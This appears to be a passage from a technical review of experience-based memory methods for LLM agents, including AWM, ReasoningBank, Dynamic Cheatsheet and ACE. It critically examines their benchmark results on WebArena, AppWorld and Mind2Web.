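ExpeL places every insight in the prompt for every task. AutoGuide, a successor described in *Scaffolded Language Models with Language Supervision for Mixed-Autonomy* (2024), attaches each insight to a description of the situation where it applies. At each step, a model summarizes the agent's current situation and selects the insights that match. This keeps irrelevant advice out of the prompt but requires extra model calls.

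Extraction itself has also become more detailed. Fang, Isahagian and colleagues (2026), in *Trajectory-Informed Memory Generation for Self-Improving Agent Systems*, describe a system from the IBM group behind the guidelines for watsonx Orchestrate. Unlike ExpeL's comparison of successes and failures, it can extract a lesson from a single trajectory. It looks for different lessons depending on how the episode went, as in this example of an online purchase:

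| What happened | Kind of lesson | Resulting tip |
|---|---|---|
| The agent checked the cart, address and payment method, then paid without trouble | Strategy | Check all three before starting a checkout |
| The agent emptied the cart one item at a time | Optimization | Use the single command that empties the cart |
| The shop rejected the checkout because there was no payment method, and the agent added one and tried again | Recovery | After this error, add a payment method before retrying |
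| The checkout failed for lack of a payment method, and the agent did not recover | Prevention | Make sure a payment method exists before starting |

The system formally categorizes tips only as strategy, optimization or recovery tips, although it also draws preventive advice from failures. The optimization tips address inefficient successes, which ExpeL treats the same as any other success.

Extraction takes three steps. First, a model labels the agent's written thoughts as analysis, planning, checking or reflection, and classifies the episode as a clean success, an inefficient success, a recovery or a failure. It takes the outcome from an evaluator's verdict if one exists, and otherwise infers it from signs in the trajectory, such as the agent correcting an error.

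Second, the model works backwards from the outcome to the decisions that led to it. An error at step 15 may result from an assumption at step 3, so the model separates the event that triggered the failure from the underlying cause. This is the credit assignment problem again, and the model can get the cause wrong, as it can in a Reflexion note.

Third, the model writes the tip, which includes concrete steps, a description of when to use it and sometimes an example of what to avoid. Each tip also includes a link to the trajectory it came from, so a developer can trace bad advice to its source.

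The system can extract tips from a whole task or from its parts. Finding the artist that Spotify recommends most often and changing a phone alarm are different tasks, but both require the agent to log in and retrieve data. To get tips that apply to both, a model divides each trajectory into subtasks, removes details such as names and email addresses, and writes two to four tips for each subtask. The system then groups tips from similar subtasks, and a model merges duplicates. If two tips conflict, the model gives priority to the one from a successful episode.

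### Results on AppWorld

Fang and colleagues extracted tips from AppWorld's training and development tasks and tested them on new tasks. GPT-4.1 both extracted the tips and acted as the agent, so the gain could not be due to a stronger model extracting the tips, as it could in ExpeL. AppWorld groups its tasks into scenarios, usually with three versions of the same request, and an agent completes a scenario only if it solves every version.

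| Tips and method of selection | Tasks solved (%) | Scenarios completed (%) |
|---|---:|---:|
| No tips | 69.6 | 50.0 |
| Subtask tips chosen by a language model | 73.2 | 64.3 |
| Subtask tips, similarity of at least 0.6 | 73.8 | 57.1 |
| Whole-task tips, similarity of at least 0.6 | 72.0 | 62.5 |
| Whole-task tips, similarity of at least 0.5 | 70.2 | 57.1 |
| Whole-task tips, similarity of at least 0.5, from the three closest tasks only | 66.7 | 48.2 |

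Similarity here measures how closely the embeddings of the new and stored descriptions match. In the last row, the agent did worse than with no tips, even though the tips came from the same collection as in the two rows above.

The gains in tasks solved are small. The best result is 4.2 points above the agent without tips, and the IBM group later treated differences under about three points as noise. Fang and colleagues compared the selection methods on the test tasks, so the best result probably overstates how much that method would gain on new tasks. They report no repeated runs.

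The gains in completed scenarios are larger, especially on the hardest tasks. With subtask tips chosen by a language model, the agent completed 10 of 21 hard scenarios (47.6%), up from 4 (19.1%), but it solved only 37 of the 63 hard tasks (58.7%), up from 34 (54.0%).

The agent thus completed six more scenarios while solving only three more tasks, because its successes became more concentrated. In the scenarios it did not complete, it solved 22 of 51 tasks without tips and 7 of 33 with them. Fang and colleagues conclude that tips make the agent more consistent across versions of a request. The counts fit that explanation, but consistency includes failing every version of a request. With only 21 hard scenarios, chance could account for part of the change.

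On the training tasks, which had supplied some of the tips, success rose from 86.7% to 91.1%. This 4.4-point gain is close to the 3.6-point gain on new tasks, which suggests that the tips contained more than solutions to particular tasks. On the development tasks, which had also supplied tips, the gain was 12.3 points. The tips did some harm on the easiest training tasks, where success fell from 100% to 94.4%.

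### Choosing better evidence for each lesson

Other systems from 2026 are more selective than ExpeL about what the extraction model reads. ExpeL pairs a successful attempt with each earlier failure on the same task, even if the failures are nearly identical. In *Beyond Outcome Feedback* (2026), the model instead receives the cleanest success and two failures of different quality. The failures come from attempts made without stored experience, because these show what the agent can't yet do reliably by itself. The system skips extraction if the attempts provide too little new evidence.

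A failed episode can also contain useful successes. An agent may find and clean the right plate, for example, then put it in the wrong place. The system in *EmbodiExp* (2026) judges each subgoal separately and keeps the successful ones even if the whole task failed. It requires evidence of each success in the observations.

Even with better evidence, a lesson's content may not be responsible for the gain, because any additional advice might make an agent more careful. *AhaBench* (2026) proposes comparing each extracted rule with unrelated, shuffled and incorrect text of the same length, while keeping the agent's tools, starting state and number of actions fixed. Neither Zhao and colleagues nor Fang and colleagues made this comparison. However, ExpeL did not improve when given insights from its original prompt examples, which suggests that generic advice is not enough.

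More experience sometimes brings diminishing returns. In *Towards Robust Tool Use in Agents via Experience-Driven Adaptive Guidance* (2026), an agent collected lessons about individual software tools. Its performance peaked at around nine experiences per tool and fluctuated beyond that.

Fang and colleagues suggest that the gains from their tips could compound, but they extracted the tips before the test and did not measure repeated rounds. ExpeL gathered all its training trajectories before it had any insights, so its early insights could not help it gather better experience for later ones.

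## Turning successful action sequences into reusable workflows

ExpeL's advice about examining objects in ALFWorld did not specify which commands the agent should use. A workflow keeps the commands in a reusable sequence of steps, with placeholders replacing the details of a particular task. In *Agent Workflow Memory* (AWM), Wang, Mao and colleagues (2024) had an agent write workflows from its own successes on websites and use them on later tasks, so early workflows could help the agent produce later ones.

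### What a workflow contains

A workflow has a description of its goal and a series of steps. Each step records what the page shows, why the agent acts, and the action as a short command. Suppose an agent finds out who placed order 0130 in an online shop. The resulting workflow describes how to find any order by its number, with {id} in place of 0130. The agent first clicks the link to the list of orders, and it stops when order {id} is on the page.

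Wang, Mao and colleagues have a language model write the workflows. They instruct it to find sequences of at least two actions that recur across tasks, and to avoid overlapping workflows. These sequences usually cover only part of a task. For example, few users will repeat a request to buy dry cat food on Amazon and have it delivered to a particular address, but many requests involve searching Amazon for a product. The model extracts the search and replaces "dry cat food" with the placeholder {product-name}.

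Some details of the original page can remain after this step. One published workflow for calculating travel times has placeholders for the start and destination, but it identifies the boxes to fill in by the numbers 158 and 163. Such numbers can change from page to page, so the agent still has to find the right box on the current page. *Inducing Programmatic Skills for Agentic Tasks* (Wang, Gandhi and colleagues, 2025) includes three AWM workflows for one shopping website that give three different numbers for the search box.

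### Learning before use and during use

The offline version of AWM needs examples of solved tasks. The model reads all the training examples for one website in a single prompt and writes a set of workflows, which stays the same for every test task. Wang, Mao and colleagues tested this version on Mind2Web, whose recorded tasks supply the examples. With GPT-4, the agent got 45.1% of steps right, compared with 36.2% for MindAct, an earlier agent without workflows. AWM completed only 4.8% of whole tasks and MindAct only 2.0%, because every step has to match the recording.

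The online version starts without examples or workflows and repeats this loop:

1. The agent attempts the next task with its current workflows in the prompt.
2. A language model reads the trajectory and judges whether the attempt succeeded.
3. After a success, a model extracts workflows from the trajectory and the harness adds them to memory. After a failure, it adds nothing.

The judge has no answer key, so it can approve a failed attempt and let a faulty workflow into memory. On new Mind2Web tasks from familiar websites, the online version got 43.6% of steps right, slightly fewer than the offline version, and Wang, Mao and colleagues suggest faulty workflows as one reason. Combining the two sets of workflows gave 44.5%, still below the offline version alone. Unlike ExpeL, the loop also doesn't learn from failures.

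Wang, Mao and colleagues kept a separate store of workflows for each website. The agent had only about seven workflows in memory on average and used them in 94% of WebArena tasks. Separate stores keep irrelevant workflows out of the prompt, but a workflow learned on the shopping site cannot help on the map site. Each store can also build up only limited experience, since even WebArena's largest website has only 187 tasks.

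### The WebArena result and the choice of baseline

With AWM, the agent solved 35.5% of WebArena's 812 tasks. BrowserGym, the best published agent that worked without human-written instructions for the websites, had solved 23.5%. Wang, Mao and colleagues report this 12-point difference as a 51% relative improvement. AWM also did slightly better than SteP, which solved 33.0% using 14 workflows written by human experts.

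BrowserGym's agent read each page both as HTML and as an accessibility tree, a text outline of the page's buttons, links and other elements. The AWM agent read only the outline. When Wang, Mao and colleagues ran BrowserGym's agent with the outline alone, it solved 15.0% of tasks, 20.5 percentage points fewer than AWM, and took an average of 7.9 steps per task, compared with 5.9 for AWM.

The larger figure comes closer to measuring the gain from adding memory, because both agents see the pages in the same format. The smaller figure is more useful to someone deciding whether to adopt AWM, because that person could instead use the better agent without memory.

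The 15.0% baseline may be too low, however. The same agent scored between 14.8% and 25.5% on the five individual websites, an average of 18.7% when weighted by the number of tasks on each. The same calculation gives 35.2% for AWM, a gain of about 16.5 points. These averages leave out 48 tasks that involve several websites, but even if the agent without memory had failed all of them, its overall score would be 17.6%.

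There is also some doubt about which model was used. Wang, Mao and colleagues (2024) named a June 2023 version of GPT-4, but in the version published at the ICML conference (2025) they named GPT-4o and reported the same scores.

The gain from AWM was smaller with stronger agents. Wang, Gandhi and colleagues found a gain of 3.6 points with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but the number of steps rose from 5.6 to 5.9. *On the Fragility of Self-Improving Agents* (Ye, Li and colleagues, 2026) compared three runs of GPT-5-mini with AWM to three runs without memory and found no gain. The researchers told the model that wrote the workflows whether each task had actually succeeded, so a mistaken judge cannot explain the result.

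In *Are Online Skill and Memory Modules Always Worth Their Tokens?*, Hajimiri, Aminbeidokhti and colleagues (2026) allowed the agent without memory 15 steps per task and the AWM agent 10, to make up for the computation that AWM uses on its workflows. They also used a simple program to remove duplicate text from the pages that the agent without memory read.

| Model | Agent without memory | Without memory (%) | With AWM (%) | Difference (points) |
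|---|---|---:|---:|---:|
| GPT-4 or GPT-4o | Best published, reads two page formats | 23.5 | 35.5 | +12.0 |
| GPT-4 or GPT-4o | Reads the same page format as AWM | 15.0 | 35.5 | +20.5 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Same agent without workflows | 32.7 | 36.3 | +3.6 |
| GPT-5-mini | Same agent without workflows | 54.8 | 54.1 | −0.7 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | Larger step allowance, four websites only | 44.8 | 39.3 | −5.4 |

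Even with its extra steps, the plain Gemini agent processed fewer tokens, about 74,000 per task compared with 99,000 for AWM. It also beat AWM with the two other models that Hajimiri and colleagues tested. The comparison does not isolate the effect of the workflows, because the plain agent had more steps and shorter pages. On WebArena's forum tasks, the plain agent needed 15 steps to match what the AWM agent achieved with 10, so the workflows seemed to save actions there, but AWM still used more tokens per task overall.

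Wang, Mao and colleagues estimated in 2025 that judging trajectories and writing workflows for AWM adds 10.8% to the cost of running the agent. They calculated this as a share of the cost of AWM's own actions, so it doesn't count the extra text the agent reads at every step once the workflows are in its prompt.

*Exploring the Pre-Conditions for Memory-Learning Agents* (Shah, Veerendranath et al., 2025) found that AWM barely helped agents running on the weaker open-weight models Llama and DeepSeek-R1, but that workflows written by a stronger GPT model raised success by 64% to 87%. Together with the 2026 results, this suggests that AWM helps most when a capable model writes the workflows for an agent that still struggles without them.

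The placeholders may matter less than the method's design implies. Wang, Mao and colleagues also tried a simple program that stored whole successful trajectories after removing duplicates and invalid actions. On WebArena, the agent solved 35.6% of tasks with these trajectories and 35.5% with the model's workflows, though it took slightly more steps with the trajectories (6.3 compared with 5.9). The program had the advantage of using WebArena's records to identify tasks that came from the same template. On Mind2Web, the agent got 45.1% of steps right with the model's workflows and 43.4% with the trajectories. Much of the WebArena gain may therefore come from having examples of success on the same website, however they are written.

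### The snowball claim

Wang, Mao and colleagues claim that AWM produces a "snowball effect", in which the agent uses its existing workflows to build more complex ones. In their main example, from the map website, the agent first learns a workflow for finding a place by its name. When a user later asks for a place's zip code, the agent follows that workflow and adds a step.

| Step | Find a place by its name | Get the zip code of a place |
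|---|---|---|
| 1 | Type {location} into the search box | Type {location} into the search box |
| 2 | Click the search button | Click the search button |
| 3 | | Read {zip-code} in the results and report it |

The example shows how compounding could work, but not how much it contributes. The new workflow is only one step longer than the old one, and a capable model could probably have found the zip code without help. To measure the effect, researchers would have to delete the first workflow and see whether the agent still learned the second.

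The learning curve for the same website gives little support to the claim. Wang, Mao and colleagues plotted the agent's average success over all the map tasks it had finished so far, which rises for about 40 tasks and then levels off. In the 2025 version, they label these parts the "rapid learning phase" and the "stable inference phase".

An average of this kind rises as long as the agent does better on new tasks than its past average, and flattens when it does no better. But Ye and colleagues found that WebArena's default order often starts with easier tasks, so the agent could still be learning even when the average is flat.

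The gap between the agents with and without memory had widened to 22.5 points after 40 map tasks. On the map website as a whole, the agent scored 43.3% with AWM and 25.5% without, a gap of 17.8 points. If these figures come from the same runs, the average gain on the remaining 69 tasks was

(109 × 17.8 − 40 × 22.5) / 69 ≈ 15 points

The gain was thus smaller in the later tasks than in the first 40, although with so few tasks the difference could be due to chance. If the gain were compounding, it would have grown instead. The curve fits a simpler explanation, that the agent soon learns the few routines most map tasks require and then has little left to learn.

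If complex workflows depend on simpler ones, an agent should learn more when the easy tasks come first. Wang, Mao and colleagues tested this on Mind2Web in 2025 and found almost no difference. The agent got 45.7% of steps right with the easiest tasks first, 45.6% with the hardest first and 45.9% in random order. Each website had fewer than 20 tasks, though, which left little room for workflows to build on each other.

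Task order mattered more in the WebArena experiments by Ye and colleagues. With one shuffled order, AWM's success rate fell from 54.1% to 49.1%, below the 54.8% that the agent achieved without memory. Losing a snowball effect could remove the workflows' benefit, but it should not make them harmful, as they seem to have been here. The simulated websites may account for part of the drop. Wang, Mao and colleagues had avoided shuffling WebArena because, they say, its tasks must stay in their original order for the websites to remain valid.

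### Workflows as programs

An agent that reads a workflow still has to carry out each step itself. Wang, Mao and colleagues also tried turning each workflow into a function, a small program that the agent can run with a single action. A login function, for example, fills in the username and password and submits the form. On Mind2Web this raised the share of correct steps from 45.1% to 46.4%, but the agent called the functions in only 18.5% of tasks.

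Fixed programs have trouble with pages that change partway through a task. When a user types "New York" into a flight-booking form, the website may offer a list of nearby airports. A function that runs from start to finish gives the agent no chance to read the list before choosing from it.

Wang, Gandhi and colleagues developed the idea into a method called agent skill induction (ASI), in which the agent tests each function before storing it. In one example, the agent had searched a shop's customer reviews for the word "satisfied" and reported the answer, 2. The method then works as follows:

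1. A model writes Python functions from the successful trajectory. Here, one opens the page of reviews and another searches it for any term.
2. The model rewrites the trajectory so that it calls the new functions.
3. The harness cuts off any ordinary actions after the last function call. Without this cut, the trajectory would still end by reporting 2, even if the functions did nothing useful.
4. The harness runs the shortened trajectory on the website, and the agent completes the task from there.
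5. The functions enter the store only if a language model judges the result correct, the trajectory uses at least one new function, and every function call changes the page.

With Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the agent solved 40.4% of WebArena tasks using ASI, 36.3% using AWM, and 32.7% without memory. It took 5.0 steps per task with ASI, 5.9 with AWM, and 5.6 without memory.

Most of this advantage seems to come from the testing. On the shopping website, the agent solved 32.6% of tasks with untested text workflows. It solved 39.0% when Wang, Gandhi and colleagues converted the tested functions into text, and 40.1% when it could run them. Running the functions added only about two tasks out of 187. AWM scored 34.8% on the same website in the main results, so small differences in this comparison may be noise. ASI was also more selective. Its functions passed the test in 15.6% of cases, while AWM added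 a workflow in 31.4%.

Wang, Gandhi and colleagues wrote longer tasks that repeat the same routines, and the functions helped much more on these. On the shopping website, the agent completed 100% of the intermediate goals with ASI, 68% with AWM and 42% without memory. Changing a billing and a shipping address took 4 steps with functions and 27 with text workflows.

ASI's functions can call earlier functions, so new skills can build directly on old ones. Wang, Gandhi and colleagues leave for future research whether this process stays stable over time. In tests by Hajimiri and colleagues, ASI scored about two points higher than AWM with each of three models, but the plain agent with more steps beat both.

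A later system tries to combine the speed of a program with the flexibility of text. Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *WebXSkill*, store each skill as a program with a written explanation of every step. The agent can run the program, or follow the explanation using its own actions and adapt when a page looks different from what it expected. They tested both options on 154 WebArena tasks:

| Model | No skills (%) | Running the programs (%) | Following the written steps (%) |
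|---|---:|---:|---:|
| GPT-5 | 59.7 | 69.5 | 68.8 |
| Qwen3.5-122B | 45.5 | 48.7 | 53.9 |

GPT-5 did about equally well whether the skills were programs or written steps. Qwen did better with written steps because it was less able to recover when a program failed. The largest gain for GPT-5 was 15 more tasks. Wang, Wu and colleagues extracted the skills beforehand from trajectories on artificial tasks, so the agent was not learning as it worked.

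Strong models may also gain little from programs that helped weaker ones. *SkillWeaver* (2025) reported a 39.8% relative improvement on WebArena with GPT-4o, using functions the agent had developed by exploring the websites. When Wang, Wu and colleagues loaded those functions into their own system with GPT-5, the agent solved 59.7% of tasks, the same as with no functions loaded.

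## Reasoning notes and playbooks that grow with use

Agent Workflow Memory learns only from successful episodes, because it stores sequences of steps that worked. Reasoning notes and playbooks can also hold warnings, checks and facts about tools, so an agent can add to them after almost any episode. A reasoning note is a short strategy that the agent retrieves for similar tasks. A playbook is a single document of strategies that the agent reads in full for every task.

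### How ReasoningBank writes and retrieves notes

In *ReasoningBank*, each note has a title, a one-sentence description and a few sentences of content. The same model acts as the agent, judges the result and writes the notes, in this order:

1. When a task arrives, the system compares its embedding with those of past tasks and finds the closest match. It puts the titles and contents of that task's notes in the prompt.
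2. The agent attempts the task. At each step it has to say whether it will use each note.
3. The model judges whether the attempt succeeded. It sees the request, the actions, the final state of the page and the agent's reply, but no right answer.
4. After a success, the model explains why the approach worked. After a failure, it looks for the cause and a way to prevent it. It writes up to three notes, which should not depend on a particular website or request.
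5. The harness adds the notes to the store. It never merges or deletes any.

In an example from Google's account of *ReasoningBank*, an agent that succeeds at a task might learn to click a "Load More" button. After a failure, it might learn to check which page it is on first, so that it doesn't keep loading results forever.

On WebArena's shopping tasks, Gemini 2.5 Flash judged its own work correctly only 72.7% of the time. In simulations with judges that were right 70% to 90% of the time, the agent's success rate changed little, though it was highest when every verdict was correct.

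### Results with retrieved notes

The researchers tested the method on the 500 software repairs in SWE-bench Verified and on 684 WebArena tasks, leaving out the map website because of technical problems.

| Benchmark | Model | Solved without memory (%) | Solved with notes (%) | Steps without memory | Steps with notes |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| WebArena | Gemini 2.5 Flash | 40.5 | 48.8 | 9.7 | 8.3 |
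| WebArena | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 46.7 | 53.9 | 8.8 | 7.4 |
| WebArena | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 41.7 | 46.3 | 8.0 | 7.3 |
| SWE-bench Verified | Gemini 2.5 Flash | 34.2 | 38.8 | 30.3 | 27.5 |
| SWE-bench Verified | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 54.0 | 57.4 | 21.1 | 19.8 |

In the same WebArena experiment, Agent Workflow Memory scored 44.1%, 47.6% and 40.8% with the three models, so with Claude it did slightly worse than no memory. The advantage of notes is less certain on the 29 tasks that involve several websites, because the average gain highlighted in the paper, 4.6 points, amounts to between one and two tasks.

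On Mind2Web, the share of correct steps rose for both Gemini models. Flash gained 4.6 percentage points on new tasks, 2.2 on new websites and 4.7 in new subject areas. For Pro, the gains were 1.2, 2.1 and 3.1. The agent still completed at most 5.1% of whole tasks in any test. Mind2Web fixes the number of steps in each task, so it cannot show whether notes shorten an episode.

In an ablation on the 187 WebArena shopping tasks, Gemini 2.5 Flash solved 39.0% without memory, 46.5% with notes from successes only, and 49.7% with notes from both successes and failures. Most of the gain therefore came from successes, and including failures added about six solved tasks. A workflow drawn from a failure can lead the agent to repeat the mistake, and Agent Workflow Memory's success rate fell from 44.4% to 42.2% when the researchers gave it failures as well.

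In one of the paper's examples, a user asks for the date of their first purchase. An agent without memory looks only at a table of recent orders and gives the wrong date. An agent with a note from an earlier task opens the full order history and finds the right date.

Judging episodes and writing notes took extra computation, but shorter episodes offset part of it, and total tokens per task rose by only 4.3%.

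### Comparing several attempts to write better notes

Memory-aware test-time scaling, or MaTTS, spends more computation on each task to learn more from it. In the parallel version, the agent makes several attempts at the same task, each with the retrieved notes in its prompt. A model then reads all the trajectories, looks for what the better attempts have in common and where the others went wrong, and writes up to five notes. ExpeL also compares attempts at one task, but it uses an evaluator to identify which ones succeeded, while in MaTTS the model has to work this out from the trajectories.

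In the sequential version, the agent makes one attempt and then rechecks it several times. Its corrections become material for notes.

Several attempts can raise the score without better notes, because a model can choose the best of them. The researchers separated these effects on the shopping tasks with Gemini 2.5 Flash:

| Method | One attempt (%) | Best of five, chosen by the model (%) |
|---|---:|---:|
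| No memory | 39.0 | 42.2 |
| Notes from each attempt separately | 49.7 | 52.4 |
| Notes from comparing the attempts | 49.7 | 55.1 |

Comparing the attempts added 2.7 points, or about five tasks, over writing notes from each one separately. The sequential version performed about equally well, at 54.5%.

The researchers also scored one attempt chosen at random from the five, which removes the benefit of picking the best. On this measure, the agent solved 53.0% of the shopping tasks, compared with 49.7% for ordinary ReasoningBank. Across all the WebArena tasks, the score rose by 2.4 to 3.0 points with each of the three models. The notes therefore seem to have improved, but five attempts per task is a lot for a gain of this size. The method also needs tasks that an agent can safely repeat, which rules out tasks like sending a payment or emailing a customer.

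### Dynamic Cheatsheet and the single document

*Dynamic Cheatsheet* (Suzgun, Yuksekgonul and colleagues, 2025) keeps all lessons in one document. Most of its tests are exam questions and puzzles that a model answers in a single turn, optionally running Python code, so most episodes are much shorter than an agent's.

The method gives one model two roles. As the generator, it answers a question with the cheatsheet in its prompt. As the curator, it rewrites the cheatsheet, adding useful strategies or code and correcting or removing entries that seem wrong. In the cumulative version, this process is

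y(i) = Gen(x(i), M(i))

M(i+1) = Cur(M(i), x(i), y(i))

where x(i) is the question, y(i) the answer and M(i) the cheatsheet. Neither role has access to the right answer, so the curator has to decide for itself whether y(i) is worth learning from. A second version, with retrieval, finds the three most similar past questions and their answers, and the curator uses them to update the cheatsheet before the generator answers.

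As a control, Suzgun and colleagues tested a model with the same detailed instructions but a cheatsheet that was always empty. The table gives the percentage of correct answers. AIME is a mathematics competition for high-school students, Game of 24 asks for an arithmetic expression that combines four numbers to make 24, and GPQA Diamond and MMLU-Pro consist of difficult academic questions.

| Task | Model | Plain prompt | Empty cheatsheet | Cumulative | With retrieval |
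|---|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| AIME 2024 | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 23.3 | 36.7 | 50.0 | 46.7 |
| AIME 2024 | GPT-4o | 20.0 | 36.7 | 36.7 | 40.0 |
| Game of 24 | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 12.0 | 10.0 | 14.0 | 14.0 |
| Game of 24 | GPT-4o | 10.0 | 19.0 | 93.0 | 99.0 |
| GPQA Diamond | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 59.6 | 60.1 | 61.1 | 68.7 |
| MMLU-Pro engineering | GPT-4o | 53.2 | 51.6 | 44.0 | 51.2 |

The headline results exaggerate the effect of memory because they compare the cheatsheet with the plain prompt. On a larger set of AIME questions from 2020 to 2024, Claude scored 6.7% with the plain prompt, 30.1% with an empty cheatsheet, and 40.6% with the full cheatsheet, so only 10.5 of the 33.9 points gained came from stored experience.

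A cheatsheet can carry a good method over to later tasks once the model has found one. Memory made the largest difference in Game of 24, where GPT-4o wrote a Python program that tried every combination of numbers and operations, saved it in the cheatsheet and used it for the remaining puzzles. Claude kept doing the arithmetic without code and never stored such a program, so its score barely changed.

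Weaker models had more trouble. GPT-4o-mini's score on AIME 2024 fell from 16.7% with the plain prompt to 13.3% with the retrieval version. Suzgun and colleagues suggest that it produced too few correct solutions to fill the cheatsheet with sound advice, and that it used the stored advice poorly. Reasoning models such as DeepSeek R1 also gained little or improved inconsistently, which they attribute partly to the models' wordy solutions.

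### Why ACE makes small edits

A curator that rewrites the whole cheatsheet has to reproduce everything worth keeping, and models often leave some of it out. Suzgun and colleagues saw curators write that the earlier content was preserved instead of copying it. Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Agentic Context Engineering*, found a more extreme case, which they call context collapse. When they ran Dynamic Cheatsheet on AppWorld, a single rewrite cut the document from 18,282 tokens to 122, and accuracy dropped from 66.7% to 57.1%, below the 63.7% of the agent without memory.

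Their method, ACE, prevents a rewrite from erasing the document by never asking a model to reproduce it. It divides the work among three roles:

1. The Generator attempts the task with the playbook in its prompt.
2. The Reflector reads the trajectory and any feedback, diagnoses mistakes and writes down the lesson. It can also label the playbook entries that the Generator used as helpful, harmful or neutral.
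3. The Curator compares the lesson with the playbook and writes only what is missing.

An ordinary program then adds the new entry, gives it an identifier and updates the counts of helpful and harmful labels. It also removes near-duplicates by comparing embeddings, either after each change or when the playbook gets too long.

Zhang and colleagues tested the small edits by having ACE rewrite the whole playbook instead. The agent solved 67.3% of AppWorld's standard test tasks with full rewriting and 76.2% with small edits. The Reflector seems to matter less, because an ACE agent without it, and with only one pass through the training tasks, still achieved about three quarters of the full gain averaged over AppWorld's four measures.

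### ACE's results and the feedback behind them

All three roles used DeepSeek-V3.1, so the lessons did not come from a stronger model. ACE learned either from separate training tasks or from the test tasks themselves, updating the playbook after each attempt. In some runs, the Reflector could compare the agent's program with a correct one, while in the others it had only the results of running the program, such as an error message.

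| Method on AppWorld | Reflector or curator sees correct solutions | Standard tasks solved (%) | Harder tasks solved (%) |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| No memory | – | 63.7 | 41.5 |
| ACE, learning from training tasks | Yes | 76.2 | 57.3 |
| ACE, learning from training tasks | No | 75.0 | 54.4 |
| Dynamic Cheatsheet, learning during the test | No | 65.5 | 52.3 |
| ACE, learning during the test | No | 67.9 | 61.4 |
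| ACE, learning from training tasks and during the test | No | 69.6 | 66.0 |

Access to correct solutions made little difference here, because the agent can already learn from a program that fails to run. The gain of 11 to 13 points on the standard tasks is larger than the 8.4 points that IBM's team later measured for ACE with DeepSeek-V3.2.

The main comparison with Dynamic Cheatsheet favours ACE because ACE had already built a playbook from the training tasks, and the paper mentions no such preparation for Dynamic Cheatsheet. ACE's lead, averaged across the four AppWorld measures, is 7.6 points with this preparation and 4.2 without it. Agents that learn during the test can also benefit from near-repeats, since most AppWorld requests appear in three versions.

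The importance of feedback is clearer in finance. On FiNER, a benchmark for labelling items in financial reports with one of 139 categories, a wrong label produces no error message. DeepSeek-V3.1 scored 70.7% without memory. ACE, learning during the test, raised this to 76.7% when its Reflector was given the correct answers, but lowered it to 67.3% when it was not. On Formula, a set of financial calculations, ACE improved the score from 67.5% to 78.5% even without the answers. Without answers, Dynamic Cheatsheet scored lower than the model without memory on both benchmarks.

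ACE can tolerate some bad lessons when most of its feedback is sound. Zhang and colleagues inserted harmful advice while ACE learned from FiNER's training examples. One harmful update every five steps reduced accuracy from 78.3% to 76.1%, and one at every step reduced it to 66.7%, below the score without memory.

ACE also helped other models. With GPT-5.1, success on AppWorld's standard tasks rose from 61.9% to 72.6% when the agent learned during the test. The 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.3 improved by only 1 to 2 points on FiNER. Zhang and colleagues attribute this smaller gain to weaker reflections.

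The later paper *Meta Context Engineering via Agentic Skill Evolution* (2026) treats ACE's three roles as one possible design and has an agent develop better procedures for itself. It reports higher training accuracy than ACE with about a fifth as many trial runs. The method's stored text ranged from 1,500 to 86,000 tokens depending on the task, so the best length for a playbook may vary widely.

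### Retrieved notes compared with a whole playbook

The table compares paraphrases of a ReasoningBank note and a playbook entry. The note is a late version from a WebArena run. The entry is an example from the instructions that Zhang and colleagues give the Curator for AppWorld.

| | Reasoning note | Playbook entry |
|---|---|---|
| Label | "User-Specific Information Navigation" | An identifier in the form ctx-00263, in a section for strategies and firm rules |
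| Advice | Check the results against the requirements of the task, and reconsider the options | Find out who someone's roommates are from the Phone app's contacts, never from payment descriptions |
| Record of use | None | Counts of helpful and harmful labels |
| When the agent reads it | When the new task most resembles the task that produced the note | Every time |

The note could apply to many websites, while the entry helps only agents with access to those apps. The entry was part of the Curator's instructions, so some of the advice in ACE's playbooks may have come from the researchers. The effect was probably limited, since AppWorld agents without a playbook also received a shorter instruction to use the Phone app for information about friends and family.

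The two designs make opposite assumptions about how much a model should read. Zhang and colleagues argue that models work better with long, detailed prompts and can pick out what is relevant. In *ReasoningBank*, however, the agent's success rate on the shopping tasks fell from 49.7% with notes from one past task to 46.0% with notes from two and 44.4% with notes from four.

These results may be compatible. AppWorld tasks share the same apps, so a fact about one app can help with many requests, and ACE removes duplicates. ReasoningBank keeps every note, and each additional past task it retrieves is less similar to the new one. Some of the length of ACE's playbook may also be unnecessary. On FiNER, a playbook limited to 10,000 tokens scored 78.6%, about the same as the 78.3% for one limited to 100,000. Neither paper compares retrieved notes with a whole playbook on the same model and tasks.

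Reading the whole playbook adds to an agent's costs. In a cost analysis on AppWorld, the ACE agent processed about 366,000 input tokens per task, compared with 172,000 for the agent without memory. Zhang and colleagues point out that providers charge less for recently processed text that they have cached. In a test with GPT-5.1, 92% of ACE's input came from the cache, which cut the cost of input by 83%. An agent without a playbook can use the cache too, so ACE may still be more expensive.

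With a playbook, the agent cannot miss a lesson through a failed search. People can also inspect the whole document and delete an entry that is outdated or contains private information.

### The case for a self-reinforcing loop

*ReasoningBank* claims most explicitly that gains can compound. It describes a "positive feedback loop" in which good notes guide the agent's attempts in promising directions, and those attempts provide material for better notes.

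In the MaTTS experiments, choosing the best of five attempts added 3.2 points without memory and 5.4 points with it, so notes made the extra attempts more useful. The scores of randomly chosen attempts showed that the extra attempts also improved the notes. But the experiments varied the number of attempts per task, so they do not measure whether the gain was larger after 150 tasks than after 50.

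As further evidence, the paper traces how the advice on navigating to a user's information changed during a run. At first the advice was to look for links. Later versions added rechecking identifiers, then using search and filters, and finally comparing the results with the task's requirements. ReasoningBank doesn't edit old notes, so each version must be a new note, perhaps written after the agent had read an earlier one. This progression is consistent with compounding, but it is a single example chosen by the researchers, and they do not report how much the later versions improved performance.

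They measure growth over time by plotting cumulative success rate on WebArena's 182 website-administration tasks. The agent with notes achieves a higher rate than the agent without them, but a constant gain would produce the same result, so it is not evidence that the benefit grows as notes accumulate.

Suzgun and colleagues argue that the early effort of finding and storing a method is worthwhile because it makes later tasks easier. In their plots of cumulative accuracy, GPT-4o improves abruptly on Game of 24 after it stores its program. With retrieval, it missed only one of the 100 puzzles, so nearly all the learning happened at the start. On GPQA Diamond, Claude improves more gradually over 198 questions, which is consistent with a growing collection of useful facts and methods.

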